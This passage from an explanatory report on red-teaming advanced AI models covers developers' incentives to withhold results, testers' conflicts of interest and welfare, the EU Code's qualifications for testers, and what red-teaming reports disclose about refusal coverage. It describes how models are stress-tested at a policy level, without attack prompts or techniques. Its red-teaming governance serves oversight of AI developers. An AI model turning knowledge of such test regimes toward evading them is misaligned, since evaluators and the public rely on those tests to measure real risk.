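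But secrecy also protects a developer's reputation. Ren and colleagues note that organisations have strong incentives not to disclose red-teaming results, and "information hazard" is a convenient reason to withhold an embarrassing number. The Code helps by barring a developer from delaying outside evaluators' publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Even then, the evaluators could publish the refusal rate and withhold the subject, as Marshall and colleagues did with CA-1.

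### Testers' interests and welfare

Experts may have a stake in what they find. A consultant who hopes for another contract may go easy on the developer, while a specialist whose field gets funding because it is dangerous may overestimate the danger. Ahmad and colleagues add that testers who get early access to a model can gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Partial funding isn't necessarily dependence, and disclosing it lets readers decide. Several AI companies contributed to BioTIER's development costs, but Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the taxonomy, prompts or analysis and didn't review the paper before submission. Paying testers the same whatever they find would remove one incentive to favor a particular result,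 but it would also remove the reward for looking harder. A second judge with no connection to the developer or the first expert is probably a better safeguard.

Testing can also harm the testers. Ahmad and colleagues warn that repeatedly thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups. They recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. In STAR, members of the targeted group noticed indirect hate speech more often than others did, so excusing them from this work could make the results worse. Organisers can reduce the harm by letting testers decline subjects, limiting their hours, and using automated judges to remove answers that nobody needs to read.

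### Official guidance on testers

The Code has the most detailed official guidance on who should test. Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Any of three qualifications can indicate either kind of expertise:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published test for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used
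- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

Developers must normally also use independent outside evaluators with both significant expertise in the domain and experience of testing models. Requiring both seems sensible, though no controlled trial supports it. These qualifications are only a rough guide to who will find gaps, because they leave out other useful skills, such as speaking a particular language.

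The Code doesn't exclude people without these qualifications. It suggests public consultations for learning about risks, and user feedback, anonymous reporting and bug bounties for monitoring a model after release. It also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, far longer than the half-day Singapore's experts had.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. That chapter covers large-scale risks, so a test of ordinary fraud would probably fall outside it.

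Other guidance is less specific about who should do the testing. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network, concentrates on running existing automated tests, which mostly measure what models can do. In the United States, a 2023 executive order, since revoked, told NIST to develop red-teaming guidelines. Ahmad and colleagues quote the order's definition of red-teaming, which mentions dedicated teams but sets no qualifications for their members.

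### What a report should disclose

Ahmad and colleagues list details that developers might choose to publish about a red-teaming exercise. The Code lists what developers must send to the EU's AI Office. Neither list asks for everything that a reader needs to judge refusal coverage:

| What a reader needs | Ahmad and colleagues' list | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Categories tested | Topics the model should refuse; tests and tasks used |
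| Number of prompts in each subtopic | Not listed | Not listed separately |
| Worst results by subtopic | Selected examples | All relevant results; at least five random samples from each test |
| Testers' backgrounds | Backgrounds and areas of focus | Reasons for choosing the outside evaluators |
| Instructions given to testers | Not listed | How the developer ran the tests |
| Model version | Listed | Listed |
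| Test dates | Listed | Not listed separately |

The Code's list of topics that the model should refuse would be especially useful to outside testers. They could compare it with their own taxonomy before sending any prompts, and see which subjects the developer had left out. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

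A report should give the number of prompts in each subtopic so that readers can tell whether a perfect score comes from five prompts or five hundred. It should include the testers' instructions, which show whether they worked from a list or searched freely. It should also describe the system prompt and filters, and state how many answers an expert read. Test dates are easy to overlook, but readers need them because a refusal rate can be badly out of date within weeks.
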